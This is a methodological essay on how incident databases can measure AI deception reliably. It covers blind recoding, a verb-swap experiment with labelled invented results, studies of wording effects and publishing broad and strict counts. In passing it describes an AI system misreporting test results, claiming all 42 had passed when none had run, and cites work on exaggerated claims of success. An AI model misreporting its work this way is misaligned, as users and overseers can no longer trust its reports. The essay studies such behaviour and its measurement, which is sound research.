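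The easiest way to test whether the rise is real would be a blind review. Reviewers would recode all 384 incidents from the two months in random order, without seeing the dates, the users' comments or the agents' later explanations. If they confirmed the same share of incidents from each month, growing error from the comments and explanations would be unlikely to explain the rise. If they confirmed 50 of the 65 incidents from the first month but only 100 of the 319 from the second, the increase would shrink from 4.9 times to two.

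### A verb-swap test

A more direct experiment would recode the same reports with only the verbs changed. A researcher would collect 200 reports of false statements by AI systems and write two versions of each. One might read "Codex lied about my tests. It said all 42 had passed, and none had run", and the other "Codex misreported my tests", followed by the same second sentence and with the same screenshots. Without that second sentence, the neutral version might contain less information, and the experiment would then measure the effect of the missing facts as well as the verb.

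A language model codes each version in a separate session, so that neither affects the other. The table gives invented results.

| | Neutral version coded as deception | Neutral version coded as something else |
|---|---|---|
| "Lied" version coded as deception | 50 | 30 |
| "Lied" version coded as something else | 6 | 114 |

The model coded 80 reports as deception when they contained "lied", and 56 when they didn't, a difference of 12 percentage points. The 164 pairs with matching codes reveal nothing about the verb's effect. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs that changed:

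(30 − 6)² ÷ (30 + 6) = 16

If the verb had no effect, about as many codes would shift towards deception as away from it, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 in one test in 20. It would reach 16 or more in fewer than one test in 10,000.

This still doesn't prove that the meaning of "lied" caused the shift, because language models can respond to any change in wording. The researcher needs control pairs that keep the same verb but differ in some other way, such as the order of the sentences. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* uses a similar control, comparing the effect of switching to a different definition with the effect of paraphrasing one, which it calls the "paraphrase floor". If the researcher's control pairs shifted 14 times towards deception and 12 times away, the statistic would be 0.15, and the 12-point difference would probably come from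 the verb.

A third version with "hallucinated" would be worth adding to test whether mechanism words make coders less likely to choose deception. If "lied" adds 12 points and "hallucinated" removes 10, a change in users' vocabulary could shift a yearly trend by more than 20 points even if the systems stayed the same.

Human coders would remember the first version of a report, so each coder should see only one. One group could read half of the reports with "lied" and half with "misreported", while a second group reads each report with the other verb. Researchers could also run both versions of each report through the filter and the merging software, where the verb may have an effect that doesn't show up in the scores.

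The verb-swap test measures how much a word influences a coder, but it doesn't show which code is correct. To find the correct code, researchers could replay complete sessions, such as those Transluce examined for exaggerated claims of success, and establish which false reports served a goal. They could then write a "lied" post and a neutral post about each session. Comparing the coder's codes with the replay results would give its sensitivity and false positive rate under each wording, for use in the correction formula.

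### Studies of wording and judgement

None of the studies described here tested human or machine incident coders, and no published study seems to have done so. Research on ordinary readers and other annotation tasks gives a rough idea of what to expect.

The largest recent experiment on readers found that anthropomorphic wording had almost no effect on their views of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version that described the systems with phrases like "think" and "make decisions", and half read a plainer version. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about control, jobs and safety testing. Another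 group read articles about the dangers of AI.

Hou and colleagues had 815 participants after excluding people who failed a reading test. They used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for or against an effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the last. The articles about danger did lower participants' confidence in safety testing and worsen their opinion of AI's effect on society.

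Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. Reading anthropomorphic wording about language models didn't lead them to use more of it, but reading the articles about danger did. This suggests that a coder who writes summaries may use mental verbs after reading an alarming story, even if an editor has removed such verbs from it.

Hou and colleagues' result doesn't transfer easily to incident coding. Their participants gave opinions about AI in general after reading neutral explanations of how chatbots work, where a word like "think" doesn't help a reader choose between two categories. A coder has to classify one event, and "lied" is an accusation about that event, so it might influence which category the coder chooses.

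Earlier research suggests that wording can matter for a specific outcome. Petersen and Almor's story about a harmful cold cure produced mixed results. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) cites an experiment in which people assigned an AI more responsibility for a painting when it was described as an agent rather than a tool. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that researchers still need controlled, long-term studies to determine how much such framing matters.

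Language models are sensitive to wording in other tasks. *DeFrame* (2026), which is mainly about social bias, reviews evidence that their answers change with positive or negative framing and with irrelevant context. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) has the most relevant numbers for coders. It reworded the instructions for a labelling task without changing their meaning. Restructuring the clauses changed the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms changed them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance.

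Synonyms had little effect in the study, which is mildly reassuring, but the study changed the codebook instead of the texts, and "misreported" isn't a synonym of "lied". The larger effects of sentence structure are a reason to include control pairs, since a 12-point shift would be unremarkable for a model whose coding changes that much with sentence structure.

The closest evidence from incident coding comes from Simon Mylius, who remarked that commentary in reports had contributed to misclassifications but gave no figures for particular words. The team behind any of the databases could run a verb-swap test on 200 reports, using a language model and the team's own prompt, and it would cost very little.

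### What to publish with a count

A database that reports deception-like incidents should publish two counts. The broad count includes every incident in which a system made a false statement or concealed something, whatever the cause. The strict count includes only those where evidence other than the user's verb and the system's later explanation indicates that the falsehood served a goal. For most incidents, nobody will know whether it did, so they belong only in the broad count.

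Publishing a single count would hide this uncertainty. Readers would take the unresolved cases for ordinary faults if a database published only the strict count, and newspapers would describe all of them as lies if it published only the broad one.

The rule for verbs should appear in a sentence or two next to the counts, because few readers will open an appendix to find the prompt. It could read: "We do not treat a user's choice of verb as evidence of a goal. We count a system's explanation of its own behaviour only if something recorded before the explanation supports it."

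The error estimate should include the raw figure, the corrected figure and an interval. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) is a good example. It used a language model to code 2,977 British police incident logs, and found evidence of mental ill health in 29.4% of them. After a correction based on human review, the estimate fell to 22.9%, with a 95% interval from 19.4% to 26.7%. Readers can see roughly how much the model overcounted.

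The interval has to reflect uncertainty about the coder as well as about the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by redrawing its data 10,000 times and letting the sensitivity and specificity vary each time. It notes that the method assumes both rates are the same throughout the data. A database that runs for years can't rely on that assumption. Whenever its maintainers change the model or prompt, they should recode an old month with the new version and publish both results, so that readers don't mistake a change in the coder for a change in AI behaviour.

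For an invented month with 60,000 screened posts, the published note might read:

The broad count was 240 incidents and the strict count was 35. We did not treat users' verbs as evidence of a goal. Reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen incidents from the broad count and rejected 20. They also checked 1,200 of the posts we had left out and found one that belonged in the count.

One missed post in 1,200 corresponds to about 50 in the whole month, about as many as the 48 incidents that the reviewers' rejections would remove from the broad count. Because this estimate comes from a single post, the true number of missed posts could be close to zero or well over 200.
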